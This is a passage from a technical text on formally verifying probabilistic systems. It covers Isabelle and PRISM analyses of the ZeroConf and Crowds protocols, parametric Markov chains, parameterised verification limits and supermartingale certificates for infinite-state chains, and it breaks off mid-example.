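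Hölzl and Nipkow took their chain from a 2003 analysis by Bohnenkamp and colleagues. The chain has a Start state, a state for each probe from Probe 0 to Probe N, and two final states, Ok and Error. The probability of picking a used address is q, and the probability that a probe exchange fails is p.

| From | To | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Ok | 1 − q |
| Start | Probe 0 | q |
| Probe n, where n < N | Probe n + 1 | p |
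| Probe N | Error | p |
| Any probe state | Start | 1 − p |

A laptop that has picked a free address still sends all its probes, because it hasn't yet confirmed that the address is free. But it can no longer cause a collision, so the chain goes straight to Ok.

The number of probes determines the number of states, which is N + 4. The number of hosts already on the network affects only q, which is 16/65024 for sixteen hosts. The Isabelle proof assumes that N is a natural number and that p and q lie strictly between 0 and 1. A single theorem stated in terms of N, p and q therefore covers every number of probes and every network with at least one host and one free address.

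### Induction over the probes

Write e for the probability of reaching Error from Start, and x(n) for the probability of reaching it from Probe n. The one-step equation gives

e = q × x(0),

x(n) = p × x(n + 1) + (1 − p)e, for n < N,

x(N) = p + (1 − p)e.

For three probes these are four equations with four unknowns, and a model checker can solve them. If N is a letter, nobody can write all the equations out. The proof instead works backwards from the last probe and shows that, for every k from 0 to N,

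x(N − k) = pᵏ⁺¹ + (1 − pᵏ⁺¹)e.

The laptop has k + 1 probes left. Either all of them fail, with probability pᵏ⁺¹, or a reply arrives and the laptop returns to Start.

For k = 0 this is just the equation for the last probe. If the formula holds for some k below N, then one probe earlier the probability is

x(N − k − 1) = p[pᵏ⁺¹ + (1 − pᵏ⁺¹)e] + (1 − p)e = pᵏ⁺² + (1 − pᵏ⁺²)e,

which is the same formula for k + 1. Setting k = N gives x(0), and substituting this into e = q × x(0) gives the theorem:

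P(Error) = q·pᴺ⁺¹ / (1 − q(1 − pᴺ⁺¹)).

The denominator is positive because q is below 1.

Isabelle did most of the algebra automatically, but Hölzl and Nipkow had to choose which equations to give it. The general one-step equation would have made it loop forever, because expanding Start leads to the probe states and expanding those leads back to Start, so they derived separate equations for particular states. In this calculation, only the induction needed more than simple rewriting.

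The Isabelle library in the Archive of Formal Proofs now contains a different proof. In *Theory Zeroconf_Analysis*, Hölzl writes down the whole solution in advance, checks that it satisfies every equation, and applies a general theorem that the equations have only one solution. Like a certificate, this proof does not depend on how anyone found the solution.

The uniqueness theorem requires a path from every undecided state to Ok or Error. Without this condition, the equations could have other solutions, as with the docked robot's equation d = d. Hölzl still uses induction to show that every probe state has a path to Error, no matter how many probes there are.

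### Using the formula

With sixteen hosts, p = 0.01 and three probes (N = 2), the collision probability is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. A designer can also work backwards from a target. The probability is at most t exactly when

pᴺ⁺¹ ≤ t(1 − q) / (q(1 − t)).

For t = 10⁻¹², the right-hand side is about 4.1 × 10⁻⁹. The left-hand side is 10⁻⁸ with four probes, which is too large, and 10⁻¹⁰ with five, so the target requires N = 4.

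The formula also covers networks that an engineer might not think to check. With three probes and half the addresses in use, the collision probability is only about 10⁻⁶. If just one address is free, it rises to about 6%, because the laptop picks used addresses thousands of times and each attempt carries a small risk. This is the worst case, since the probability increases with q. With six probes, the probability stays below 10⁻⁶ even in this case, and therefore for every number of hosts that leaves an address free.

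Hölzl and Nipkow also proved a formula for the average cost, where cost is waiting time plus a penalty for a collision. They first had to show that the laptop reaches Ok or Error with probability 1 and that the average is finite. The cost equation for Start has the form c = a + bc, which infinity also satisfies, so algebra alone can't rule out an infinite average.

The next table uses the same p and q, a wait of two milliseconds per probe, and a penalty of one hour for a collision:

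| Probes | States in the chain | Collision probability | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10.9 ms |
| 2 | 5 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.1 ms |
| 3 | 6 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.0 ms |
| 4 | 7 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹² | 8.0 ms |
| 5 | 8 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 10.0 ms |

Sending two probes gives the lowest average cost, but meeting a target of 10⁻¹² takes five. The best choice depends heavily on the waiting time. If each wait lasted two seconds, sending one probe would give the lowest average cost.

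### Crowds

Reiter and Rubin introduced Crowds in 1998 to let people browse the web anonymously. The initiator, a member who wants to contact a server, sends its request to a random member of the crowd, possibly itself. Whoever receives the request passes it to another random member with probability f, and otherwise delivers it to the server. Each member on the path knows only its immediate neighbours. Some members are collaborators who pool what they see to identify the initiator.

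For a crowd of J members, H of them honest, the chain has a start state, one initial state for each honest member, one forwarding state for each member and an end state, for a total of J + H + 2 states. In Isabelle the members form an arbitrary finite set, so the theorems hold for every crowd size. This proof took about four times as many lines as the one for ZeroConf.

The identity of the member who delivers a request to the server gives no information about who initiated it. Hölzl and Nipkow proved that the two are statistically independent, which makes sense because the initiator always starts by choosing among all members at random.

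Collaborators on the path are more dangerous. The probability that the request ever reaches one is

h = (1 − H/J) / (1 − fH/J).

Let h be the probability that a request being forwarded eventually reaches a collaborator. The next member is a collaborator with probability 1 − H/J. With probability H/J it is honest, and it then forwards the request with probability f, which returns the request to the same position as before. Hence h = (1 − H/J) + (H/J)fh. All honest members behave alike, so a larger crowd doesn't add unknowns as extra probes do in ZeroConf.

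For J = 20, H = 17 and f = 0.8, the probability is 0.15/0.32, or about 0.47. If the crowd grows to 2,000 members but still has three collaborators, the probability drops to about 0.007. If collaborators make up 15% of the crowd at every size, it stays at about 0.47.

A collaborator who receives the request sees which member sent it. Given that the path meets a collaborator, the probability that this sender is the initiator is

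1 − f(H − 1)/J,

which is 0.36 in the example. With probability 1 − fH/J = 0.32, the collaborator is the first member to receive the request, so the sender must be the initiator. Otherwise the sender is equally likely to be any of the seventeen honest members, which adds 0.68/17 = 0.04.

Reiter and Rubin call the initiator "probably innocent" if this probability is at most one half. For H > 1, Hölzl and Nipkow proved that the condition holds whenever

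f ≥ J / (2(H − 1)).

In the example, f must be at least 0.625. Since f is below 1, the condition also requires H − 1 to exceed J/2, so a crowd where half the members are collaborators can't meet the condition.

This guarantee is an average over initiators, and it holds however unevenly the members use the system. Suppose one honest member makes 90% of the requests. The probability is still 0.36, but when a collaborator receives a request from that member, the chance that the member started it is about 99%. The guarantee therefore gives this member very little protection.

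Hölzl and Nipkow also bounded the information that the collaborators gain on average when they see the sender. It is at most

(1 − f(H − 1)/J) × log₂ H bits.

In the example, the bound is about 1.47 bits, while identifying one of seventeen equally likely initiators takes 4.09 bits. The bound isn't tight, since the exact value is about 0.58 bits. Quantities of this kind are not among the probabilities that PCTL describes, but Isabelle users can define them from general mathematics and prove theorems about them.

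Both proofs model the whole protocol as a single chain. Hölzl and Nipkow say they could have modelled each Crowds member separately and proved that the members together produce this chain, but they left that step out.

### ZeroConf in PRISM

*Performance Analysis of Probabilistic Timed Automata using Digital Clocks* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2006) used PRISM to study a much more detailed version of ZeroConf. It considered one new host joining a network of 20 or 1,000 others, with one to six probes and message loss rates of 0, 0.001 and 0.1.

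Messages in the PRISM model take up to a second to arrive and may wait in a buffer. After ten conflicts, the new host pauses for a minute before trying again. After probing, it sends two announcements, and if another host objects, it can defend the address or give it up. For the version where old messages stay in the buffer, PRISM's *IPv4 Zeroconf Protocol* lists 31,954 states with one probe and 307,768 with four. The chain in the Isabelle proof has four states with one probe and seven with four. The number of other hosts again affects only the probability of picking a used address.

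The model leaves the exact delays and some of the host's decisions open, so it is an MDP, and PRISM computes a lowest and a highest collision probability. With 1,000 hosts, four probes and no message loss, the highest probability is 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. The Isabelle formula tends to zero as p does, so it does not account for this failure. The collision happens because messages about an earlier address can delay the new probes in the buffer, and the reply then arrives after the host has started to use the new address. If the host clears its buffer before choosing another address, the probability falls to zero.

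For the version with a cleared buffer and K probes, the Isabelle formula reproduces PRISM's highest probability with K − 1 exchanges and its lowest with K + 1. Each exchange of probe and reply fails with probability p = 1 − (1 − ℓ)², where ℓ is the probability that the network loses any given message. The results match the published values to the precision given, except that for 20 hosts, two probes and a loss rate of 0.001, PRISM's lowest probability is 2.4 × 10⁻¹² and the formula gives 2.5 × 10⁻¹².

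| 1,000 hosts, four probes, loss rate 0.001 | PRISM | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, with three exchanges |
| Lowest probability | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁶, with five exchanges |

This is probably because, in the worst case, the reply to the last probe comes too late to stop the host, while in the best case, the first announcement gives the host one more chance to discover the conflict. This agreement was calculated from the published tables, so it doesn't prove that the pattern continues for other sizes. But it suggests that most of the extra detail only changes how many probes are useful, whereas the uncleared buffer creates a new way to fail.

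### Crowds in PRISM

The PRISM analysis of Crowds covers an attack that the Isabelle proof leaves out. Members must build new paths when the crowd changes, and collaborators may recognise, for instance from cookies, that several paths come from the same person. Shmatikov's *Probabilistic Model Checking of an Anonymity System* models three to six such paths in crowds with 5, 10, 15 or 20 honest members. The models range from 1,198 to 10,633,591 states.

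Shmatikov merged all the collaborators into a single adversary and ended each path as soon as it reached this adversary. Both steps shrink the model without weakening the attack, but the size is still written into the model. The PRISM code that Shmatikov published as *Crowds Protocol* has a separate command for each supported number of honest members, so a user who wants any other number has to write a new command.

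In a crowd of 20 honest members and four collaborators, with f = 0.8, each path on its own satisfies probable innocence. But PRISM calculated that the collaborators see the initiator as the sender at least twice with probability 8.9% over three paths and 30.5% over six.

A larger crowd can also make the evidence stronger. If the collaborators have seen the initiator at least twice after six paths, the probability that they have seen no other member twice is 86.9% with five honest members and one collaborator. With 20 honest members and four collaborators, it is 96.1%. Shmatikov discovered this effect through model checking and believed nobody had reported it before.

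The single-path formulas from Isabelle can extend part of this result to every size. The probability that one path reveals the initiator as the sender is

a = h × (1 − f(H − 1)/J),

or about 0.183 for the crowd of 24. If the paths are independent, the probability of at least two such observations in six paths is

1 − (1 − a)⁶ − 6a(1 − a)⁵ ≈ 0.304.

This differs slightly from PRISM's 30.5% because the PRISM code rounds the share of collaborators from one sixth to 0.167.

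a is at least 1 − H/J, since the first member to receive the request may be a collaborator. So if one member in six is a collaborator, six linked paths reveal the initiator at least twice with probability above 26%, however large the crowd is. PRISM can find this weakness in particular crowds, but showing that no crowd is large enough to avoid it requires a general argument like this one. This calculation was done on paper. For Isabelle to check it, someone would have to add repeated paths to the model and prove that they are independent.

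## Can automatic tools cover every size too?

In the ZeroConf proof, a person had to choose the induction and find the formula for the remaining probes. Programs can do some of this work, depending on what varies. A parametric Markov chain has a fixed set of states and uses symbols instead of numbers for some transition probabilities, and an algorithm can handle any such chain. In the similarly named parameterised family, the number of states grows with the size of the system, and no algorithm can handle every such family.

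### Probabilities as symbols

Suppose the fast robot's image classifier misses an unknown share m of obstacles. The robot still meets an obstacle on 10% of its steps and docks with probability 0.09. While running, it therefore crashes with probability m/10 and keeps running with probability 0.91 − m/10. A tool can remove the loop at the running state as in path abstraction, but with m left as a symbol. The probability of ever crashing is then

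(m/10) / (0.09 + m/10) = m / (m + 0.9).

This is a rational function, one polynomial divided by another. A miss rate of 10% gives a crash probability of 0.1, as before. If the owner wants a crash probability of at most 0.05, the miss rate must be at most about 4.7%, so the developers have a target before they train the classifier.

In a longer chain, the tool also removes whole states. Suppose a process moves from A to B with probability x and otherwise fails for good. From B it returns to A with probability y and otherwise reaches its target. Removing B gives A a loop with probability xy and a direct transition to the target with probability x(1 − y). Removing the loop then gives

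x(1 − y) / (1 − xy).

The same function appears as an example in *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (2022), which lists PARAM, PRISM and Prophesy among the tools that use state elimination. Spel, Junges and Katoen note in *Are Parametric Markov Chains Monotonic?* (2019) that the size of such functions can be exponential in the number of parameters, and that they are typically very large even with one or two.

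### Checking a whole range of values

The robot's crash probability rises with m, so checking the highest miss rate in a range is enough to cover the whole range. In other chains, the probability can fall and then rise. In one example from Spel and colleagues, the probability of reaching the target is p + (1 − p)², which is 0.79 at p = 0.3, 0.75 at p = 0.5 and 0.91 at p = 0.9. If the requirement is at least 0.77, both ends of this range pass but the middle fails. Deciding whether the probability only rises or only falls is, in general, at least as hard as verifying the chain, so their program looks for a simple condition that is sufficient to guarantee it.

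Parameter lifting avoids computing the function. It replaces each symbolic probability with the interval of values it can take, then computes the worst case as if each probability could vary independently. *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a chain whose only path to the target has probability p(1 − p)q, which must stay below 0.2 when p is between 0.3 and 0.6 and q is between 0.6 and 0.7. If the three transition probabilities vary independently, they can be 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, and their product, 0.294, exceeds the limit. But p and 1 − p can't be 0.6 and 0.7 at once, and the true maximum is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.175, which is within the limit.

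When the pessimistic estimate is too high, the tool splits the range and tries again. For p between 0.3 and 0.4, the estimate is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.196, which passes. For p between 0.4 and 0.6, it is 0.252, so the tool must split that range further. The whole proof takes at least six checks. Heck and colleagues reduce this to one by first merging the two transitions that depend on p. The tool can then use the fact that p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, which gives an estimate of 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175.

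The underlying problem is hard. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Katoen and colleagues, 2020) shows that deciding whether any parameter values raise a Markov chain's reachability probability to a given threshold is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in many variables has a real root, which places it between NP and PSPACE. With a fixed number of parameters, the problem takes polynomial time for Markov chains and is in NP for MDPs. Chains with independent intervals can be checked in polynomial time for any number of intervals, so the pessimistic estimate is quick to compute.

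Merging transitions can make verification much faster. On one benchmark, Heck and colleagues used it to verify an instance with 100 parameters in two seconds, while the version without merging reached the one-hour time limit on an instance with five. In another test, a power-management controller had 16 yes-or-no design choices and two continuous parameters. The tool proved a bound for all 65,536 designs in 0.62 seconds, compared with almost 12 minutes when it checked them one by one.

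These experiments used value iteration with the default precision of 10⁻⁶, and some required bounds within 10⁻⁵ of the best value found. Stopping too early could affect these results as described earlier, unless the implementation has a sound stopping rule.

Sampling can handle larger models but doesn't prove a bound. In *Log-Derivative Trick for Parametric Markov Chains*, Gall, Hasuo and Seiller (2026) simulate runs to estimate how the result changes with each parameter. They tested this on chains with up to about 260,000 states and used it to optimise chains with 5,000 states and 100 parameters. Such estimates are still useful for finding a bad case. Heck and colleagues used gradient descent with exact gradients to find a nearly worst case, then used parameter lifting to prove that no other values were much worse.

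### When size affects only a probability

A tool for parametric chains can sometimes cover every system size. In ZeroConf, the number of hosts affects only q, the probability of picking a used address. If the tool keeps p and q as symbols, the result for three probes covers every number of hosts.

The same is true of the probability that a Crowds request reaches a collaborator, which depends on the crowd only through r, the honest share of its members. A chain with a few states is therefore enough for every crowd, and state elimination gives the same formula as the Isabelle proof, with r in place of H/J:

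(1 − r) / (1 − fr).

With a forwarding probability of f = 0.8, the result is at most 0.2 for a crowd of any size in which at least 95.3% of members are honest. A program can do all the algebra, but someone still has to prove that the small chain represents every crowd. The method also can't treat ZeroConf's number of probes as a symbol, because every extra probe adds a state.

### Why no program can handle every family

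Any computer program can be turned into a family of systems, where the system of size n runs the program for n steps and fails if the program halts by then. Each system is finite, so a model checker can determine whether it fails. But all the systems are safe exactly when the program never halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program. Since each system fails with probability 0 or 1, the argument also rules out a general method for proving a bound such as 1% at every size.

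Parameterised verification is undecidable in general. Lin and Rümmer (2016), in *Liveness of Randomised Parameterised Systems under Arbitrary Schedulers*, credit this result to a 1986 paper by Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen, *Limits for Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems*. Automatic tools therefore have to restrict the families of systems they handle, or accept that some searches will never finish.

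### Cut-offs and counters

A cut-off is a size c such that if every system up to size c is safe, all larger ones are too. Once someone has proved a cut-off, an ordinary model checker can establish safety at every size by checking only the systems up to size c. But c can be huge. *Parameterized safety verification of round-based shared-memory systems* (2022) gives exponential lower and upper bounds on the cut-off for one class of distributed algorithms, so an error may first appear at a size far beyond what a model checker can explore.

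A cut-off for a numerical bound can't be based only on which transitions are possible. In the earlier example, where a system fails if any component fails, the system's failure probability first exceeds the 1% limit at 101 components if each component fails with probability 10⁻⁴, but at 10,051 if each fails with probability 10⁻⁶, even though the possible transitions are the same in both cases.

Because identical processes are interchangeable, counter abstraction records only how many are in each local state. It then limits each count to a few values, such as "none", "one" and "more than one", which gives a single finite model that covers any number of processes. *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Precise (0,1)-Counter Abstraction* (2024) is about a version with only two values.

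The limited counts make probabilities hard to preserve. If more than one component is running and each fails with probability 10⁻⁴, the chance of at least one failure could be 0.02% or almost 100%, depending on how many there are. The abstract model can still show that a failure is impossible, but its bound on the probability of failure may be close to 1.

### States as words

Regular model checking represents each state of a system as a word, with one letter for each process. Lin and Rümmer use a protocol by Israeli and Jalfon as an example. Processes in a ring may hold tokens, and a scheduler repeatedly chooses a process that has one. That process passes its token to the left or right with equal probability, and two tokens that meet merge into one. The goal is for exactly one token to remain.

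If T stands for a process with a token and N for one without, the word TNTN describes a ring of four processes with two tokens. A finite automaton, which reads a word one letter at a time and has a fixed number of states, can recognise all words that contain at least one T. A transducer is an automaton that reads two words side by side and accepts them if the system can move from the first to the second. For example, it accepts the pair TNNN and NTNN. Two small automata can therefore describe rings of every length.

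The problem is still undecidable in this form, but a suitable certificate makes it checkable. The certificate consists of a set of words and an ordering between words of equal length. The set must contain every state the system can start in or reach. Until the system reaches its goal, every choice the scheduler can make must have some possible random outcome that leads to a word in the set that is lower in the ordering. There are only finitely many words of each length, so a run of such steps can't continue forever without reaching the goal.

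Lin and Rümmer's program searches for a pair of automata that describes such a certificate. A logical constraint solver proposes a pair, and an exact check either accepts it or finds a counterexample, which the program adds to the constraints. If no automata of the current size work, the program tries larger ones. The search may never end if the family has no certificate that finite automata can describe.

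The system therefore reaches its goal with probability 1, at every size and under every scheduler. The program can ignore the actual probabilities because each system in the family is finite. As in the earlier argument about finite chains, it is enough that the system always has a chance of at least ε > 0 of reaching its goal within m steps.

### What "with probability 1" leaves out

Both ε and m can depend on the size. Suppose an Israeli–Jalfon ring of n processes has two tokens on opposite sides. Each move changes the distance between them by one, up or down with equal probability, so they take (n/2)² moves on average to meet. That is 2,500 moves for 100 processes and 250,000 for 1,000. The chance of reaching the goal within 10,000 moves is 99% for the smaller ring and about one in a million for the larger. The proof covers both rings, but it doesn't show whether the protocol will finish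 by an engineer's deadline.

Similarly, claims that a failure has probability 0 depend only on whether some path leads to that failure, so tools for non-random protocols can prove them without using probabilities.

Hong, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Bisimulation for Parameterized Systems*, later restored the probabilities. They express the probabilities as whole-number weights, encode the weights as words, and check that two systems behave identically, probabilities included. They used this method to prove anonymity in protocols where participants compute a joint result without revealing their secrets. The result is quantitative because it shows that probabilities are equal at every size, but it doesn't bound the probability of failure.

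| Protocol | Proved for every size | Fastest reported time |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment of FireWire's symmetry breaking | Success with probability 1 | 1.3 seconds |
| Herman's self-stabilising protocol, on a line | Success with probability 1 | 1.5 seconds |
| Israeli–Jalfon | Success with probability 1 | 4.6 seconds |
| Lehmann–Rabin dining philosophers | Success with probability 1 | 10 minutes |
| Dining cryptographers, one-bit secrets | Anonymity | 6 seconds |
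| Dining cryptographers, secrets of any length | Anonymity | 28 seconds |
| Grades protocol | Anonymity | 35 seconds |

Lin and Rümmer proved the first four results, and Hong and colleagues proved the other three. The dining philosophers were much harder than the other protocols, and the program succeeded only when it used the fact that rotating the table changes nothing. Herman's original protocol runs on a ring, where an unfair scheduler can prevent success, so Lin and Rümmer put the processes in a line.

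Hong and colleagues also assume that all the probabilities are multiples of one fixed positive number. This rules out directly modelling the earlier design, in which each component fails with probability 0.01/n, because that probability becomes arbitrarily small as n grows. People have often had to find the argument themselves for numerical results that hold at every size. Kwiatkowska and colleagues recount that McIver and Morgan's conjecture about the slowest starting configurations led to a series of papers with gradually tighter bounds before anyone proved it.

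### Splitting a system into parts

Compositional reasoning checks each component separately to try to avoid building a model of the whole system. *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2025) extends this to components that have both choices and symbolic probabilities. Its example is a sender, a broadcast channel and a receiver, whose reliability depends on network conditions. The goal is to show that the message arrives with probability at least 0.7 for every parameter value in a given range.

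The argument has three parts. The sender faces a collision with probability below 0.1. If that is true, the channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 0.8. If the channel meets that bound, the receiver gets the message with probability at least 0.7. Once a tool or a person has established all three claims, the rule gives the result for the whole system without constructing its combined states. Mertens and colleagues also prove a rule for showing, by checking the components separately, that a result only rises or only falls as a parameter increases. This can make parameter lifting faster.

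Someone still has to choose the intermediate bounds of 0.1 and 0.8. If they are too strict, a component will fail its check, and if they are too loose, the last step won't reach 0.7. So a bad choice can prevent a proof even when the system meets its requirement.

The number of components is also fixed. To cover a chain of any number of relays, someone would need to prove by induction that each relay preserves the same guarantee. If each relay independently loses 1% of messages, no positive guarantee of delivery holds for every chain length, for the same reason that a constant hazard makes failure certain eventually. The designer would first have to change the protocol, for instance by adding more retransmissions as the chain grows.

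## How is a bound proved for a chain with infinitely many states?

Suppose a system keeps a reserve, such as a stock of spare parts, that starts at 20 units. At each step the reserve rises by one with probability 0.6 or falls by one with probability 0.4, and the system fails if the reserve ever reaches 0. The reserve has no maximum, so this Markov chain has infinitely many states. As in a finite chain, each state has an equation, but a program can't solve infinitely many equations one at a time.

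A supermartingale certificate extends the earlier certificates for finite chains to chains with infinitely many states. It is a non-negative function V of the state that is at least 1 at every unsafe state and doesn't rise on average in one step from any other state. As before, the value of V at the initial state is an upper bound on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state.

For the reserve, V(x) = (2/3)ˣ works. V(0) is 1, and for every x from 1 upwards,

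0.6 × (2/3)ˣ⁺¹ + 0.4 × (2/3)ˣ⁻¹ = (2/3)ˣ × (0.4 + 0.6) = (2/3)ˣ.

This one line covers every state because x stays a symbol. The bound is (2/3)²⁰, or about 3.0 × 10⁻⁴. A formula in *Introducing Divergence for Infinite Probabilistic Models* (Finkel, Haddad and Ye, 2023) shows that the bound is also the exact probability.

### Ville's inequality

To see why the bound holds, stop each run as soon as it fails, so that V keeps its last value from then on. Before a failure V doesn't rise on average, and afterwards it doesn't change. After n steps its average is therefore still at most V(start). Runs that have failed by then have a value of at least 1, and all other runs have a value of at least 0, so

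P(failure within n steps) ≤ average of V after n steps ≤ V(start).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on n, so the bound holds for unlimited time.

This is a case of Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. In gambling terms, someone who starts with 0.0003 dollars, can't go into debt and never gets a favourable bet has at most a 0.03% chance of ever holding a dollar. In *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace the use of such functions in stochastic safety, where they are called barrier functions, to this inequality.

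V must never be negative. For example, the function V(x) = 1 − x equals 1 at the failure state and falls by 0.2 on average at every step, but it equals −19 at the start, which can't be a bound on a probability.

For a chain with infinitely many states, someone has to prove the condition on averages by algebra or give it to a solver, because a checker can't test it state by state as it can with a finite certificate. If the states are continuous, the average is an integral.

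### Cutting the chain off

Another approach is to cut the walk off at 30 and give the remaining 31 states to a model checker. The modeller then has to decide whether a run that reaches 30 counts as safe or unsafe. If it counts as safe, the model checker computes a failure probability of 2.96 × 10⁻⁴. This is only a lower bound, because it leaves out runs that climb to 30 and later fall to 0. If it counts as unsafe, the upper bound is 1, because the walk reaches 0 or 30 with probability 1. Moving the cutoff to 1,000 brings the lower bound closer to the true probability but leaves the upper bound at 1.

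The walk lacks a property called decisiveness, which Abdulla, Ben Henda and Mayr defined in *Decisive Markov Chains* (2007). A chain is decisive for a set of target states if a run from any state reaches, with probability 1, either a target state or a state from which no target state can be reached. Every finite chain is decisive. In the walk, the reserve could always fall many times in a row, so failure stays possible from every state. Yet 99.97% of runs never fail, and those runs never reach either kind of state.

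If the system also retires safely with probability 0.01 at each step, and otherwise moves as before, the probability of failure is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. The probability that a run is still undecided after k steps is at most 0.99ᵏ, so the chain is decisive and cutting it off works. With the edge at 30, the upper bound is still 0.64, which is too high to be useful. With the edge at 300, the lower and upper bounds are 1.21 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.25 × 10⁻⁴.

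*Quantitative Reachability Properties Beyond Decisiveness* (2026) proves that a chain is decisive exactly when, for every starting state and every positive share of runs, however small, some finite number of steps leaves at most that share undecided. The usual algorithm, described in *About Decisiveness of Dynamic Probabilistic Models* (2023), explores the tree of possible runs, raising a lower bound from 0 and lowering an upper bound from 1. It also has to recognise states that can no longer reach the target, and *Beyond Decisiveness of Infinite Markov Chains* (2024) points out that this requires reachability to be decidable for the kind of model being checked.

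Abdulla and colleagues give two conditions that guarantee decisiveness:

- **Finite attractor.** Every run reaches some fixed finite set of states with probability 1. This holds for processes that communicate over channels of unlimited length, if each message in transit has a fixed chance of loss at every step. With a loss rate of 1%, a channel holding more than 100 messages loses more than one per step on average, while the processes add at most one, so the queue keeps getting short again.
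- **Global coarseness.** From every state, the probability of reaching the target is either 0 or at least some fixed α > 0. The reserve meets this condition if the target is a stock of 100 or more, since the chance of getting there from any positive level is at least 0.6¹⁰⁰. It doesn't meet the condition if the target is 0, because the chance of falling that far becomes arbitrarily small as the reserve grows.

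The same walk is therefore decisive for overflow but not for running out. A decisive chain has a failure probability below 1 only if it can reach states from which failure is impossible, like the robot's dock. A system that keeps getting safer but never becomes completely safe needs a different argument.

### A bound at the edge

Finkel and colleagues give a method that discards states the chain is unlikely to reach, as well as states from which it is unlikely to reach the target. The method works if a computable function bounds these small probabilities and only finitely many states remain. They call chains with such functions divergent. The reserve chain is divergent because the probability of failure from x is at most (2/3)ˣ.

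The method is most useful when the available certificate is crude. The function 0.7ˣ is also a valid certificate for the reserve, since 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4/0.7 is about 0.991. On its own it gives a bound of 7.98 × 10⁻⁴, more than twice the true value. But a model checker can analyse the states below the edge exactly and use the crude certificate only for runs that reach the edge:

| Edge | Edge safe (lower bound) | Edge unsafe (upper bound) | Edge fails with probability at most 0.7ˣ (upper bound) |
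|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.61 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 | 3.95 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 30 | 2.96 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 | 3.18 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 50 | 3.01 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 | 3.01 × 10⁻⁴ |

How far out the edge must be depends on how quickly failure becomes unlikely. Finkel and colleagues also consider walks whose probabilities change with the state, as they do when a network becomes congested. Let ρ(m) be the probability of stepping down from m divided by the probability of stepping up. The walk reaches 0 with probability 1 exactly when the sum of the products ρ(1) × ρ(2) × … × ρ(n) over all n is infinite.

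An upward tendency at every state is therefore not enough for safety. If ρ(m) = m/(m + 1), the reserve is always more likely to rise than to fall, but the products are 1/(n + 1) and their sum is infinite, so the system eventually fails. If ρ(m) is the square of that ratio, the products are 1/(n + 1)² and their sum is finite. Starting from 20, the system then fails with probability about 3%. At a reserve of 20, the chance of rising is 51.2% in the first system and 52.4% in the second, so an engineer who estimated these chances from data could easily confuse the two systems.

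The second system also needs a far larger finite model. For this method to give an interval no wider than 10⁻⁶, the edge has to be at about 1.2 million, compared with 36 for the original walk.

### When a certificate exists

Every true bound has a certificate, which makes the proof rule complete. One such certificate is V(x), the exact probability of ever failing from x. It is non-negative, equals 1 at unsafe states, and elsewhere equals its own average one step later. *Complete ω-regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues, 2026) states this completeness result for chains on general state spaces, including continuous ones.

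Completeness doesn't provide a way to find V, and the exact probability may have no usable formula. The earlier argument about halting programs also applies here, because a program with unlimited memory is a chain with infinitely many states. If the program never halts, some certificate establishes that. But a search that found a checkable certificate for every program that never halts would solve the halting problem, so every automatic search must fail on some of these programs.

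### Finding one

People find certificates by hand when the system is simple enough to suggest a formula. A program usually starts with a template, which fixes the form of V and leaves some numbers open. For the reserve, the template V(x) = aˣ turns the condition at every state into the single inequality

0.6a² − a + 0.4 ≤ 0,

which holds for a between 2/3 and 1. The smallest value gives the best bound.

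The choice of template can also make a useful bound impossible to prove. For the reserve, no polynomial works, even though a good exponential certificate exists. A polynomial that stays non-negative for all large x is either constant or grows without limit. If it grows, its average rises at each step for large enough x, because the reserve tends to move up, so it cannot be a certificate. That leaves only constants of at least 1, which give no useful bound.

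When the template suits the system, algebra can remove the phrase "for every state" from the conditions. Suppose a solver needs cx + d to be non-negative for every x ≥ 1. It is enough to find non-negative numbers λ and μ with

cx + d = λ(x − 1) + μ,

which means c = λ and d = μ − λ. A condition on infinitely many values of x has become two equations. Farkas' lemma guarantees that this works for linear inequalities in any number of variables, and theorems known as Positivstellensätze play a similar role for polynomials. Cao and colleagues add that several of the standard conditions are convex, meaning that any weighted average of two certificates is also a certificate. Convex optimisation can then search for a polynomial one.

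The third approach is learning. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes programs that fit a neural network to sampled states and then use a solver to check the conditions everywhere.

The search for a certificate sometimes fails because the requirement is unachievable. Cao and colleagues give the example of a system that must stay in a bounded region while Gaussian noise, which has no maximum size, disturbs it at every step. The system eventually leaves with probability 1, so no certificate can prove a bound below 1 on the probability of leaving. An engineer can still ask how likely the system is to reach a target before it leaves.

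For instance, a reserve that rises or falls with equal probability always runs out eventually, but from 20 it reaches 40 first with probability 1/2. The function v(x) = x/40 proves that this probability is at least 1/2, because v is 0 at failure, 1 at the target, and never falls on average in between. This rule for lower bounds is valid only if the system must eventually reach failure or the target. Otherwise it could give a false bound, as in the claim that a docked robot crashes with probability 1.

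### Certificates for a range of parameters

*Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) extends certificates to systems whose probabilities contain unknown parameters. It adds the parameters to the state and keeps them constant throughout the run. An ordinary certificate for the enlarged system is a function V(s, u) of the original state s and the parameters u, and it proves a bound for every parameter value in the range.

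In their example, an object starts at a position between 2 and 3. While it is between 0 and 100, each step changes its position by

a + u₁ + u₂ × noise.

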